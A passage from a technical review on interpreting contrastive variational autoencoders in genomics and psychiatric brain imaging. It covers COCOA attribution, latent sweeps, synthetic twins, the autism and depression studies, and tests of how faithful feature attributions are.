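Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, see two limitations in RELAX and the label-free method. Both explain only why a sample resembles itself, and neither specifies what it should resemble less. Their method, COCOA, lets the user choose a group of samples C, called the corpus, and a comparison group F, called the foil. It then explains the function

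γ(x̃) = average of cos(f(x̃), f(c)) over C − average of cos(f(x̃), f(v)) over F

The cosine of two vectors is their inner product after scaling each to length 1. Writing u(x) for f(x) scaled in this way, the function becomes

γ(x̃) = u(x̃) · w, where w = average of u(c) over C − average of u(v) over F

The vector w is a direction in latent space that points towards the group and away from the foil. A feature scores highly if it moves the sample in that direction. Rotating the latent space also rotates w, so the scores stay the same. Unlike label-free importance, COCOA can separate severity from dose if the user can find groups that differ in one but not the other.

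Lin and colleagues evaluated COCOA on image networks with two metrics, deletion and insertion. For deletion, they started with the full image and replaced its pixels with those of a blurred copy, highest-scoring pixels first. After each step, they recorded the probability that a classifier assigned to the group's class based on the representation. If the scores are good, this probability drops quickly and the area under its curve is small. For insertion, they started with the blurred copy and restored the highest-scoring pixels first, so a large area is better.

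These are the results with integrated gradients when the image belonged to the same class as the group. The X-rays show normal and abnormal bones and joints, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of everyday objects and animals:

| What the scores explain | X-ray insertion | X-ray deletion | CIFAR-10 insertion | CIFAR-10 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the image itself (label-free) | 0.631 | 0.513 | 0.403 | 0.249 |
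| Similarity to the image itself, minus foil | 0.690 | 0.453 | 0.401 | 0.243 |
| Similarity to the group | 0.653 | 0.500 | 0.355 | 0.249 |
| Similarity to the group, minus foil (COCOA) | 0.807 | 0.330 | 0.386 | 0.230 |
| Random scores | 0.624 | 0.629 | 0.329 | 0.329 |

On the X-rays, COCOA did much better than the label-free method, whose insertion score was hardly better than random. Neither the group nor the foil achieved much without the other. On CIFAR-10, COCOA had the better deletion score but a slightly lower insertion score, though the 95 per cent confidence intervals for insertion overlap. (The label-free method in this comparison uses the cosine, as RELAX does, not Crabbé and van der Schaar's inner product.)

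The attribution method can matter more than the function it explains. When Lin and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with RISE, which scores pixels by hiding random parts of the image, COCOA's insertion score on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.386 to 0.663, and the label-free score rose to 0.630.

The comparison also favours COCOA, because the metrics measure the probability of the group's class and only COCOA's scores use information about the group. This matters most when the image and the group belong to different classes. In that case, COCOA with integrated gradients had an insertion score of 0.647 on the X-rays, while the label-free method scored 0.394, slightly below random. The label-free method was never meant to explain why a normal X-ray partly resembles abnormal ones, so its low score isn't really a failure.

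COCOA needs few examples, which would be useful for a rare disease subtype. It could work well with a single image in the group, and results were similar for all group sizes of 20 or more. Other work also explains differences between groups. *DiffCAM* (2025) builds saliency maps for vision models from differences between features. *Latent space arithmetic on data embeddings from healthy multi-tissue human RNA-seq decodes* subtracts controls from patients in the latent space of an ordinary VAE to look for the genes involved in 25 diseases.

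### Patients and controls as group and foil

A cVAE already has a target dataset and a background dataset, which seem natural choices for COCOA's group and foil. No published study appears to have used them this way. Researchers have usually interpreted salient variables by relating them to outside measurements. *Understanding heterogeneity in psychiatric disorders* cites applications that include comparisons with symptoms, disease progression and gene expression. The scvi-tools guide presents contrastiveVI as a way to extract target-specific structure, estimate gene activity and test for differences in it.

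Using all the patients as the group and all the controls as the foil would probably fail. The KL penalty pulls the patients' salient values towards a bell curve centred on zero, which is also where the controls' values should be. For example, if four patients have salient values of (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), their average is (0, 0), so there is no direction from the controls to the patients, even though every patient differs from the controls. The group should instead be a subset of patients, such as one cluster in the salient space.

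The controls cause two more difficulties. The model in *Brain contrastive modeling reveals depression subtypes with distinct treatment response and progression*, like Abid and Zou's original, passes data from healthy controls only through the encoder for shared features, so the salient encoder's output for them could be anything. MM-cVAE and contrastiveVI avoid this with penalties that pull controls towards zero. Cosine similarity then works poorly, because it treats nearly identical controls at (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) as complete opposites. Lin and colleagues also tested a version of COCOA with plain inner products, which would be safer here.

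With these changes, the analysis would go as follows:

1. Train a model that pulls the salient values of controls towards zero.
2. Choose a group of patients C and a set of controls F, and pass both through the salient encoder.
3. Compute the direction w = average of s(c) over C − average of s(b) over F.
4. For each patient in the group, apply integrated gradients to the function s(x) · w, using individual controls as baselines, and average the scores.

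In the example with one gene for severity and one for dose, a group of severe cases averaging (2, 0) gives w = (2, 0) when the controls are at zero. The patient with x = (2, 1) then has gene scores of (4, 0), compared with (4, 1) from the label-free method. The dose gene scores zero because dose does not distinguish this group from the controls.

An analyst who wants to know what separates one subtype from the others might prefer to use the remaining patients as the foil. If the salient values average zero across all patients, this makes almost no difference. The remaining patients' average is then on the opposite side of zero from the group's, so w becomes longer but keeps its direction, and the genes keep their ranking. The ranking would change only if training had left the average across all patients well away from zero.

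This procedure can explain only what the encoder has learned. If age has leaked into the salient variables and the group is older than the controls, genes related to age will score highly, and a reader won't be able to tell from the scores that this is a mistake. Lin and colleagues also warn that COCOA cannot explain a group that the model has learned nothing about. For a model like SepVAE, whose salient variables barely detected autism, an attribution method would still return a complete ranking of brain regions, but much of it could be noise.

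## What can be learned by altering latent values and by comparing them with outside data?

Altering a cVAE's latent values and decoding the result shows how the decoded data change, in units a reader can inspect, such as voxels or gene counts. Comparing the latent values with outside data, such as symptom scores or genotypes, shows whether the values carry relevant information. Researchers have relied on these two approaches more than on feature attribution. The results support claims about the salient variables as a group but give little reason to think any single variable corresponds to a single biological mechanism.

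### Sweeping one latent variable

A latent traversal, or sweep, changes one latent variable step by step and decodes each value. For a salient variable it goes like this:

1. Choose a value for *z*, either zero or that of a real sample.
2. Choose starting values for the salient variables in the same way.
3. Move one salient variable through a range, such as −2 to 2, and keep everything else fixed. (The prior has a standard deviation of 1, so this covers most plausible values.)
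4. Decode at each step and compare the outputs.

Abid and Zou did this for the digits on grass, holding *z* at zero and varying two salient variables over a grid. The cVAE produced clean 0s, 1s and 2s, although every digit in its training data appeared on grass. An ordinary VAE given the same test produced digits mixed with grass, with more grass around the 0s than the 1s, and no 2s. Because the cVAE's grid has three kinds of digit but only two axes, each digit occupies a region and neither variable represents a digit by itself.

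In the model of celebrities with glasses, one salient variable seemed to control the direction of the glasses and the other their transparency or presence. A second model, of celebrities in caps, had variables for the cap's colour and position. An ordinary VAE trained only on people with glasses also learned a variable related to glasses, but varying it changed skin colour and background too. The cVAE's separation was also incomplete. When Abid and Zou decoded the people in caps from the salient variables *s* alone, some facial features remained, perhaps because the two sets of variables are correlated in complex ways.

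With tabular data, a sweep produces a list of changes. Kim and colleagues (2024, *Frontiers in Psychiatry*) propose "latent contribution scores" for an ordinary VAE trained on brain connectivity in autism, which measure how each connection changes as the latent representation changes. The same calculation would work for the genes in a cVAE.

Sweeps are easy to overinterpret. The result depends on the fixed *z*, so a single sweep describes one kind of patient. Repeating it with *z* from many real patients would show how much the effect varies. The direction of the sweep may also be arbitrary. If the salient space has rotated so that its first variable rises with severity and falls with dose, sweeping that variable will show severity increasing as dose decreases.

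A sweep can also produce combinations of latent values far from the training data, even when each value is ordinary on its own. Suppose two salient variables have a correlation of 0.9 among the patients. Moving the first to 2 while the second stays at 0 gives a combination 4.6 standard deviations from the centre, after allowing for the correlation. Training has not constrained the decoder's output there. Plotting the swept points over the patients' own latent values would show this.

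Finally, a decoder trained to minimise squared error produces blurred output. It returns roughly the average of all samples that share the same latent values, so it loses any detail those values don't encode. A feature that doesn't change when a latent variable is swept may be unrelated to that variable, or the decoder may be unable to reproduce the feature.

### Decoding a sample with and without its salient values

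Paired reconstruction asks what the whole salient block contributes to one sample. The program encodes sample x, decodes it once with its own salient values and once with zeros in their place, and subtracts:

d(x) = f(s(x), z(x)) − f(0, z(x))

Each entry of d(x) corresponds to one input feature and has that feature's units. For a patient's brain scan, f(0, z(x)) is an image of a brain with the patient's shared characteristics and none of the disease-specific ones. Autism researchers call this image a "synthetic twin".

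Rotating the salient space leaves d(x) unchanged, so d(x) avoids one weakness of sweeps. But d(x) describes all the salient variables together, so it can't separate severity from dose.

Subtracting one reconstruction from the other is better than subtracting the twin from the original scan. The original contains detail that is missing from both *s* and *z*, and this detail would appear in the difference as if it were part of the disease. With two reconstructions, much of the blur cancels. Averaging d(x) over all patients can also mislead, because patients on opposite sides of zero may have opposite changes that cancel.

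Aglinskas and Anzellotti present the synthetic twin as an improvement on matching patients to real controls, since it can account for factors that nobody thought to match. That advantage depends on *z* containing those factors and nothing else. In Lopez and colleagues' rotating counterexample, two models fit the data equally well but assign different *z* values to the same patient, so the patient's data can't be used to tell which model's twin is right. For a patient of average age and large body size, one model would decode a twin of the same age and size, while the other could decode an older twin of average size.

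Twins also become less reliable if patients and controls have different distributions of *z*. During training, the decoder receives zeros in place of *s* only with *z* values from controls, so it extrapolates when it builds a twin from a *z* unlike any control's.

The effect of altering latent values is easy to check when a disease is visible in the image. Louiset and colleagues trained SepVAE on brain images with tumours. When they fixed the salient variables at their reference value, the tumours disappeared and the general shape of the brain remained. Most psychiatric disorders leave no such visible mark, so researchers have turned to simulated data.

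*Understanding heterogeneity in psychiatric disorders* used simulated brains made by deforming a template. Every brain expanded or shrank as a whole, and the "patients" also had changes in specific regions, which differed between two subtypes. The shared deformations were on average 2.4 times as large as the disease-specific ones. The researchers clustered the patients by their salient values and subtracted the twins from the reconstructions. The resulting maps correlated at 0.87 with the true map of each subtype. Maps from an ordinary VAE reached about 0.41, but the researchers had to compute those differently, by subtracting the average control from the average of each cluster. The 0.87 is probably optimistic, because real brains vary in far more ways than one template growing or shrinking.

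*CASL-VAE* describes a harder test with the measured volumes of 145 brain regions. The researchers took healthy people's data and shrank 14 regions by a random amount, so the original measurements served as the true twin. They then compared each generated twin with the true one by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same pattern:

| Model | 10–20% shrinkage | 10–30% shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Non-contrastive baseline | 0.55 | 0.52 |
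| SepVAE | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| CASL-VAE | 0.58 | 0.58 |

SepVAE did no better than the baseline when the shrinkage was mild. CASL-VAE was the best of the three, but its twins were only rough approximations. One likely reason is that the model blurs individual detail, because it has only 15 common variables to describe everything individual about a healthy brain. The comparison includes only these three models, and using the patient's own measurements as the "twin" might have scored higher, because the simulation left 131 of the 145 regions unchanged. A generated twin may therefore be a reasonable guide to which regions the disease affects but a poor approximation of the patient's own brain.

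### Differential expression in contrastiveVI

The scvi-tools version of contrastiveVI has paired reconstruction built in. It can decode each cell with *s* set to zero, which gives the "background" normalised gene activity, and with the inferred *s*, which gives the "salient" activity. Subtracting the background values from the salient values gives the effect of the salient block on every gene in that cell.

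The library's differential-expression function does something else. It compares two groups of cells, such as two clusters in the salient space, and by default it uses the salient output for both. A typical analysis would go like this:

1. Compute the salient values of the treated cells and cluster them.
2. Choose two clusters to compare.
3. Decode every cell in both clusters with its own *s* and *z*.
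4. Test each gene for a difference in decoded activity.

According to the guide, this focuses the comparison on variation enriched in the target cells. But the salient output still includes *z*. Suppose the decoded activity of a gene is 10 + 5z + 4s, where *z* tracks cell division. Both clusters have an average *s* of 1, but *z* averages 1 in the first cluster and 0 in the second. The salient outputs average 19 and 14, so the gene appears to differ between two drug responses, although the whole difference comes from cell division. Subtracting each cell's background output before comparing the clusters leaves an average of 4 in both. With a nonlinear decoder, the subtraction would cancel the effect of *z* less exactly, but it would still be worth doing.

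Comparing treated cells with controls can miss some of the treatment's effect. If the user tells the function which cells are the targets, it can use the background output for comparisons that include cells outside that set. That output sets *s* to zero even for the treated cells, so the comparison leaves out any effect the model assigned to *s*.

These outputs give a list of genes for a group of cells, and the guide does not claim that they show more. It states that individual latent dimensions "are not guaranteed to be independently interpretable".

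### Naming latent variables by association

Researchers can use outside data to name a cVAE's salient variables, which training leaves unlabelled. The simplest way is to correlate each variable with each measurement, such as age, dose or a symptom score. With 10 variables and 20 measurements there are 200 correlations, and about 10 would pass the usual 5 per cent significance threshold by chance even if none of the variables were related to the measurements. The correlations also depend on the orientation of the latent axes, so a second training run could spread one clear correlation over several variables.

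Representational similarity analysis compares distances between patients rather than individual latent variables. The analyst calculates the distance between each pair of patients in the salient space and on an outside measure, such as symptom severity. If pairs that are farther apart in the salient space also tend to differ more in severity, the space reflects similarities in symptoms. Rotating the space doesn't change the result, but the analysis covers the space as a whole and can't show which latent variable is related to severity.

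An analyst can use labelled examples to look for a direction in the salient space that corresponds to a concept such as severity. The analyst would pass data from patients whom doctors have labelled mild or severe through the salient encoder, then train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier's weights give the direction, and its accuracy on new patients shows whether the salient space contains information about severity. This method can recover a factor that rotation has hidden. In the earlier example of a 45-degree rotation, neither new variable tracks severity alone, but giving each a weight of 0.71 recovers it.

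However, if severe patients are also older or take higher doses, the classifier will use those differences too, and the "severity" direction will partly reflect age or medication. A fair test would match the examples on such factors. It would also run the same classifier on *z*, because a concept that both blocks contain is not specific to the salient one. High accuracy also doesn't show that the decoder uses the direction, but a sweep along it can check that.

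For gene data, analysts can label a latent variable with the name of a known gene set, such as the targets of p53. They rank genes by their correlation with the variable, or by how much they change in a paired reconstruction, and test whether the set is unusually common near the top. Suppose the model covers 2,000 genes, 50 of which belong to a set of 200 inflammation genes. By chance, the top 100 genes would include an average of 100 × 50/2,000 = 2.5 from the set, so finding 5 is a twofold excess. If the analyst mistakenly compares against all 20,000 or so human genes, the expected number drops to 100 × 200/20,000 = 1, and the same result looks like a fivefold excess. This mistake is easy to make because models usually include only the most variable genes.

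A significant gene set is also weaker evidence than it may seem. The expression levels of genes in a set tend to rise and fall together, so one underlying change can move many of them to the top of the ranking. Several drugs with different mechanisms may also all trigger inflammation or a stress response, in which case the set's name describes an effect of the drugs without identifying the mechanism.

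### The autism study

The best-known attempt to interpret a cVAE's salient variables is *Contrastive machine learning reveals the structure of neuroanatomical variation within autism*, by Aglinskas, Hartshorne and Anzellotti (2022). They trained a cVAE on brain scans from ABIDE I, with 470 autistic participants as the target and 512 controls as the background. (Two later articles from the same group swap these numbers, but the sample sizes in the original analyses fit 470 autistic participants.) For comparison, they trained an ordinary VAE with the same number of parameters and latent features.

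They used representational similarity analysis with Kendall's τ, which here compares one pair of participants with another. It is the share of comparisons in which the pair further apart in the brain features is also further apart on the outside measure, minus the share in which the order is reversed. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.05 means that the two orderings agree 52.5 per cent of the time and disagree 47.5 per cent. These are the results among the autistic participants:

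| Outside measure | Ordinary VAE | Shared features | Autism-specific features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner type | 0.04 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| Age | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Gender | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Diagnostic subtype (DSM-IV) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Symptom severity (ADOS total) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Everyday skills (Vineland) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

As expected of a contrastive model, scanner type was encoded almost entirely in the shared features, and the clinical measures were more closely related to the autism-specific features. The training data indicated whether each person had an autism diagnosis but included no information about symptoms, age or scanners. The ordinary VAE's features showed no relationship with ADOS or Vineland scores, so separating shared from autism-specific variation helped.

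The correlations are very small, though. The same kind of analysis gave 0.21 for the disease-specific features in the simulated brains described above, where the researchers knew the size of every planted effect. The real correlations are far below 0.21, which is a fairer benchmark than 1. Aglinskas, Schwartz and Anzellotti (2023), in *Disentangling disorder-specific variation is key for precision psychiatry in autism*, acknowledge that "effect sizes remain small". They suggest that the symptom measures may be too coarse, that brain anatomy may not reflect the relevant differences, or that the model may miss them.

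Most of the p-values are below 0.001, which makes the results look stronger than they are. The tests have nine degrees of freedom, so the analysis was probably repeated ten times on the same people. If so, a small p-value means that the correlation was stable across repeats, but it is weak evidence that other people would show the same relationship. The slightly negative correlation with scanner type also has a p-value below 0.001, although there is no obvious reason why people scanned on the same machine should have less similar autism-specific features. The correlation with ADOS severity is no larger in magnitude than the one with scanner type.

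Age was related to the autism-specific features about as strongly as any clinical measure was, but this result is ambiguous. Aglinskas and colleagues interpret it as an interaction between age and autism, because earlier work had found that brain anatomy changes differently with age in autistic people. The same correlation would appear if ordinary ageing had leaked into the autism-specific features, and similarity analysis can't distinguish the two explanations. They found the same mixed pattern for IQ, with values of 0.02 for the autism-specific features and 0.01 for the shared ones.

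### Replication in people with 16p11.2 variants

Aglinskas and colleagues then applied the trained model, without adjusting it, to scans of 121 people from the Simons Variation in Individuals Project. Other researchers had collected these scans at other sites. Some participants were missing a stretch of chromosome 16 known as 16p11.2, and others had an extra copy of it. Both variants raise the likelihood of autism.

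The shared features again matched scanner type and age better than the autism-specific features did, by 0.09 and 0.06 respectively. The autism-specific features matched diagnostic subtype better, but by only 0.01 (p = 0.044). They had a clearer lead, of 0.05, in reflecting who had a genetic deletion and who had a duplication.

This is the most persuasive part of the study, because the genotype is an objective measurement that the model had no access to. It is good evidence that the salient block contains information related to autism that carries over to new people and scanners. It doesn't show that any one salient variable represents the effect of 16p11.2, and the researchers don't claim that it does. More than 200 such variants are linked to autism, so this one probably accounts for a small part of what the features represent.

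### From latent features to brain regions

Aglinskas and colleagues located the autism-specific variation with synthetic twins:

1. For each autistic participant, they decoded a twin with the autism-specific features at zero.
2. They calculated the deformation that would turn the twin's brain into the participant's.
3. At each point in the brain, they measured how much the tissue had to expand or shrink. This measure is the Jacobian determinant of the deformation, which is separate from the decoder's Jacobian.
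4. They ran PCA on the 470 resulting maps and kept the first two components, which together explained about 20 per cent of the variance.
5. For each component, they mapped the regions whose expansion or shrinkage was correlated with it.

The final maps are easy to read because they come from a linear method applied to images. They show principal components of the decoded differences, so it is still unclear what the cVAE's own latent dimensions represent. The maps also leave out the other 80 per cent of the variance.

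The first component involved regions including Broca's area, which is important for language. It was weakly correlated with the ADOS scores for communication (τ = 0.09, p = 0.017) and stereotyped behaviour (τ = 0.10, p = 0.023). The second included regions associated with social cognition, but correlated with the communication score (τ = 0.08, p = 0.039) and not with the social score (τ = −0.04). Naming the second component after its regions would therefore have wrongly suggested that it was correlated with social symptoms.

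These tests do treat participants as the unit of analysis, and their p-values are much higher than the earlier ones. Two components and three symptom scores gave six tests, and none of the results would survive a standard Bonferroni correction, which would require a p-value below 0.0083. The researchers call the behavioural measures relatively coarse.

### Continuous dimensions or subtypes?

Psychiatrists have long debated whether autism consists of distinct subtypes or varies continuously. Aglinskas and colleagues fitted Gaussian mixtures to the latent features and chose the number of clusters with a standard criterion that penalises extra ones. A single cluster fitted the autism-specific features best in all 100 samples they drew from the model, while three clusters fitted the shared features best. They concluded that autism-related brain anatomy varies along continuous dimensions.

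The KL penalty makes this conclusion less certain because it favours a single cluster. Several clusters can still form, as they did in the shared features, which are subject to the same penalty. But when a latent variable carries little information about a person, samples from the encoder look much like the prior, which has one cluster by definition. This could plausibly have happened with the autism-specific features, given how weakly they relate to symptoms. *CASL-VAE* similarly notes that subtle or overlapping subtypes may fail to form separate clusters in models of this type.

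The simulation study only partly addresses the objection. With 500 simulated patients, clustering on the salient features recovered two planted subtypes well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.79. The score fell to 0.53 for three subtypes and 0.28 for five, so several subtypes could go undetected in a sample the size of ABIDE I. The researchers also told the clustering program how many subtypes to look for, so the simulation did not test whether the method can tell one cluster from several.

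SFARI, the research programme that helped fund the autism study, notes in its summary that subtypes may still exist in other data, such as genetics or functional connectivity. Bhavna, Sharma and Rosado-Muñoz (*ACVAE*, 2026) have since used a contrastive model to look for autism subgroups in functional brain scans and relate them to gene expression.

### Later studies of other disorders

Several groups have taken the same approach. One group studying Parkinson's disease found salient features that correlated with clinical severity and separated patients with slow progression from those with fast progression. Kabir, Kurkin and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive machine learning reveals in EEG resting-state network salient features*, combined a contrastive model with a classifier for autistic children's brain waves. They reached an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms,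 of up to 95 per cent and traced the result to weak connectivity in the frontal lobe. This finding concerns how autistic children differ from others and doesn't show what the salient variables capture about differences among autistic children.

In *Disorder-specific neurodynamic features in schizophrenia inferred by neurodynamic embedded contrastive variational autoencoder*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2024) used a contrastive model that includes equations for brain activity over time to study 456 patients and 471 controls. They then used partial least squares, which finds a weighted sum of brain features and a weighted sum of symptoms that vary together. One pair of sums involved negative and general symptoms, and another involved positive symptoms such as hallucinations.

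This suits a cVAE better than correlating one variable with one symptom, because the method finds its own directions in the salient space. Ding and colleagues compared the brain pattern for each pair with an atlas of gene activity across the brain to suggest molecular mechanisms. The atlas describes other people's brains, so a match means that certain genes are normally active in the affected regions, but it isn't evidence that those genes behave differently in the patients.

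The largest follow-up, *Brain contrastive modeling reveals depression subtypes with distinct treatment response and progression*, used a cVAE trained on scans of resting brain activity from 1,590 patients with depression and 1,308 controls. It repeated the similarity analysis to compare the depression-specific features with the shared ones. The specific features had the largest advantage for medication status, with τ about 0.14 higher, so they may partly reflect medication rather than depression itself. For the score on a standard depression scale, the advantage was close to zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.001 to 0.012.

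The model correctly treated the effects of antidepressants as salient, but a reader who takes "depression-specific" to mean "caused by depression" will misunderstand these features. Age was also more closely related to the specific features than to the shared ones, by about 0.07. This is the opposite of the result in the autism study and could be a sign of leakage.

Unlike the autism researchers, this team reported two subtypes, one with higher activity than controls in visual, attention and other networks, and one with lower activity in much the same regions. They used K-means, which always divides the data into the number of groups requested, and chose that number with measures that can only support two or more groups. The subtypes contained 802 and 788 patients. Cutting one continuous dimension in half would also produce two groups of nearly equal size with opposite patterns.

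The researchers repeated the whole analysis on a second dataset and again found two groups. But the first subtype, which had raised activity in the middle occipital and temporal areas in the original data, had lowered activity in those areas in the new data. The researchers describe the patterns as consistent because the differences involved the same networks. The subtypes may still be useful, since the first responded better to medication and magnetic stimulation, but the two halves of a continuum could also differ in treatment response.

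### Using latent variables without naming them

A cVAE can also be useful when nobody interprets its variables. In *Disease-associated loci share properties with response eQTLs under common environmental exposures*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how genetic variants affect gene activity in cells exposed to nicotine, caffeine or ethanol. (This is a different Lin from the co-author of COCOA.) The team grew stem cells from 51 people into mixtures of many cell types and measured gene activity in 1.4 million cells.

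The cells changed continuously as they matured, and the geneticists needed to place treated and untreated cells on the same developmental paths. They trained contrastiveVI on 2,000 genes with 30 shared and 30 treatment-specific variables. They built a network of similar cells from the shared variables alone and used it to reconstruct seven paths, such as the one from stem cell to neuron. They gave each cell a position along its path, called pseudotime. They then looked for genetic variants whose effect on a gene changed with pseudotime, and found them for 614 genes.

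The geneticists named none of the 60 latent variables and didn't need to. The paths depend on which cells are close together, so rotating the shared space would not have changed them. The geneticists could also check the result without interpreting the model. Expression of known marker genes rose and fell along the paths as expected, and an estimated 77 per cent of the variant effects found in untreated cells on the path to neurons also appeared in an earlier dataset.

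Choosing the shared variables also helped show how ethanol affects development. Ethanol slows the development of neurons, so treated cells tend to be less far along a path that untreated cells also follow. This effect therefore belongs in the shared variables, like the cell death in Norman and colleagues' experiment. On the reconstructed path, ethanol-treated cells were more common at the early stages and rarer at the late ones.

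To find which genes and pathways the treatments affected, the geneticists compared the measured counts of treated and control cells of each type. They found 10,023 genes that responded to ethanol in at least one cell type and tested the ranked genes against 50 standard gene sets. The biological labels in their paper, such as cell proliferation and the response to toxic substances, therefore describe differences in measured gene activity rather than in latent variables.

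## How well do the explanations hold up when tested?

No published study appears to have tested feature attribution on a cVAE. On other networks, some attribution methods produce almost the same picture with random weights as with the learned ones. Two of the most popular methods are often no better than random guessing at predicting how the output responds to a change in one feature. Researchers have tested paired reconstruction directly on contrastive models, using the simulated brains and the artificially shrunken brain regions, and the results ranged from good to rough. For anything else, cVAE users have to rely on evidence from other kinds of model or run the tests themselves.

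Four separate questions are at stake, each with its own test:

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Is the explanation faithful to the model? | Scramble the model's weights, or remove the features with the highest scores, and see what changes |
| Is it stable? | Retrain the model from a new random start or with other settings, and explain it again |
| Does it recover a real pattern? | Plant a known pattern in the data and see whether the explanation finds it |
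| Does it help a person? | Give people a task that they can do well only if they understand the model |

An explanation that passes one test can fail another. An edge detector is perfectly stable because it finds the same outlines in a photograph every time, but its output doesn't depend on any classifier. An explanation can also be faithful to a cVAE with leakage and still miss the disease.

### Scrambling the weights

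Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known test of faithfulness in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed saliency maps for trained image classifiers, replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps. A map that describes what the network has learned should change. The maps from plain gradients did change, but those from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed the same however much of the network was random.

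With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores stopped matching the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the sizes stayed similar, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture. This similarity remained because each score is the pixel's difference from the baseline multiplied by an average gradient. With a black baseline, black pixels score zero whatever the weights are, so the outline of the object remains visible.

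This weakness comes from the formula, so it also applies to a cVAE's encoder. Most genes in a single cell have a count of zero. With a baseline of zeros, those genes score zero in any encoder, trained or not, and genes with high counts tend to score highly. A plausible list of genes for a cell type could therefore partly reflect the counts rather than anything the cVAE has learned.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained classifiers on shuffled labels until the classifiers had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. The integrated-gradients maps changed, mainly in sign, but still showed the shapes of the digits, so an analyst could have mistaken them for real explanations.

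Passing such tests is only weak evidence in a method's favour, because a method that returned fresh random noise each time would also pass. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises using the layer-by-layer version to evaluate explanations.

### Removing features creates impossible inputs

Deletion scores, such as those Lin and colleagues used for COCOA, have a weakness as a test of faithfulness: with its top-ranked features removed, an input may be unlike anything in the training data. Suppose two genes always have the same activity in real cells, and compare two encoders:

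s_A = x₁

s_B = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂)

Encoders A and B give the same output for every real cell. For a cell with x = (2, 2), both return 2. Setting gene 2 to zero leaves s_A at 2 but raises s_B to 22, so by this test gene 2 would appear irrelevant to encoder A and vital to encoder B. Because the encoders differ only on cells that don't exist, the data can't be used to choose between them, and the answer a user gets may depend on the random starting weights.

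Replacing a gene's value with one from a real control instead of zero helps, as does replacing correlated genes together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports this grouping with a proof that single-feature scores cannot represent some very simple functions when one group of features is correlated, whereas scores for groups can.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A positive score does not guarantee that raising the feature would raise the output, though people often read it that way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can fail completely for integrated gradients, SHAP and any other method that is complete and linear. A method is linear if, for a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, it gives each feature the score it would get if that feature's function were the whole model.

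Two encoders that use a single gene show the problem:

s_A(x) = ReLU(x)

s_B(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 3 ReLU(x − 2)

Suppose a patient has x = 3 and the baseline is 0. Both encoders return 3 for the patient and 0 for the baseline. Completeness requires the scores to add up to that difference, so the gene gets a score of 3 in both cases. But s_B peaks at x = 2 and then falls, so raising the gene's activity a little would raise s_A and lower s_B. A reader couldn't tell from the score whether the encoder's output would rise or fall.

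The theorem extends this to models with many features. Fix a sample, a feature and a small interval around the feature's current value, and pick any two ways the output might behave within it, such as rising and falling. There are models that behave in each way and still give the feature the same score. A user who has only the score therefore can't beat guessing:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Here sensitivity is the chance of reporting a fall in the output when it falls, and specificity is the chance of not reporting a fall when it rises, each for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, a sum of 1.

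The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the small interval. It also assumes that the class of models is flexible enough to behave one way near the sample and another way further off, as ReLU networks of moderate size can. The proof doesn't require a classifier, so the result applies to a cVAE's salient encoder if that encoder is flexible enough. For the same reason, it should apply to label-free or COCOA scores computed with integrated gradients or Shapley values.

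The theorem does not apply in every case. In a linear model, the scores give the right answer. The plain gradient, which is 1 for s_A and −1 for s_B, is also right for very small changes. And in both encoders, the score of 3 correctly measures how much the gene contributes to the difference between the patient and the baseline, which is what a cVAE user needs to know when asking what separates a patient from a typical control. But the score does not justify concluding that more of the gene would mean more of the disease signal, or that a gene with a score of zero has no effect.

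The theorem concerns the worst case, and the scores may work better on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten retrained networks for each. They moved one feature at a time through 20 values to find the true response, then checked whether the scores could predict it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to the level of guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods, such as the gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. Gene data are also tabular, but most of the tables in these experiments had only about ten features.

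The reliable alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten features and a model with limited steepness, about 20,000 evaluations would detect sensitivity more than 90 per cent of the time with no false alarms. The number of evaluations rises exponentially with the number of features that change together, so nobody can test every combination of 2,000 genes. Testing one gene at a time is feasible, since trying 20 values for each of 2,000 genes takes 40,000 passes through the encoder per patient. The user learns exactly what the encoder does, but some of the altered cells will again be impossible.

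### Elaborate methods against simple controls

Several research groups have tried to improve integrated gradients with generative models. They replace the straight line from a black image with a curved path of more realistic images, and report large gains. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, point out that this changes both the starting image and the shape of the path at once.

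Matched controls tested the effects of the starting image and the path separately, using three image datasets, two classifiers and nine measures of quality. One control kept the starting image but straightened the path. With a diffusion model as the generator, the straight path did significantly better in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in 3. With a second generator, PixelDiT, it did better in 10 and worse in 13. Another control gave each picture a starting image meant for a different one. This should have made the results worse if the pairing mattered, but it improved them in 33 of 96 comparisons and worsened them in 7.

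The simplest control used no generator at all, only a straight line from random noise. These are average results across the datasets and classifiers:

| Start and path | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Similarity of maps for different classes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image, straight line | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.61 |
| Average over real images, straight lines | 0.174 | 0.372 | 0.48 |
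| PixelDiT path | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.58 |
| Diffusion path | 0.156 | 0.320 | 0.61 |
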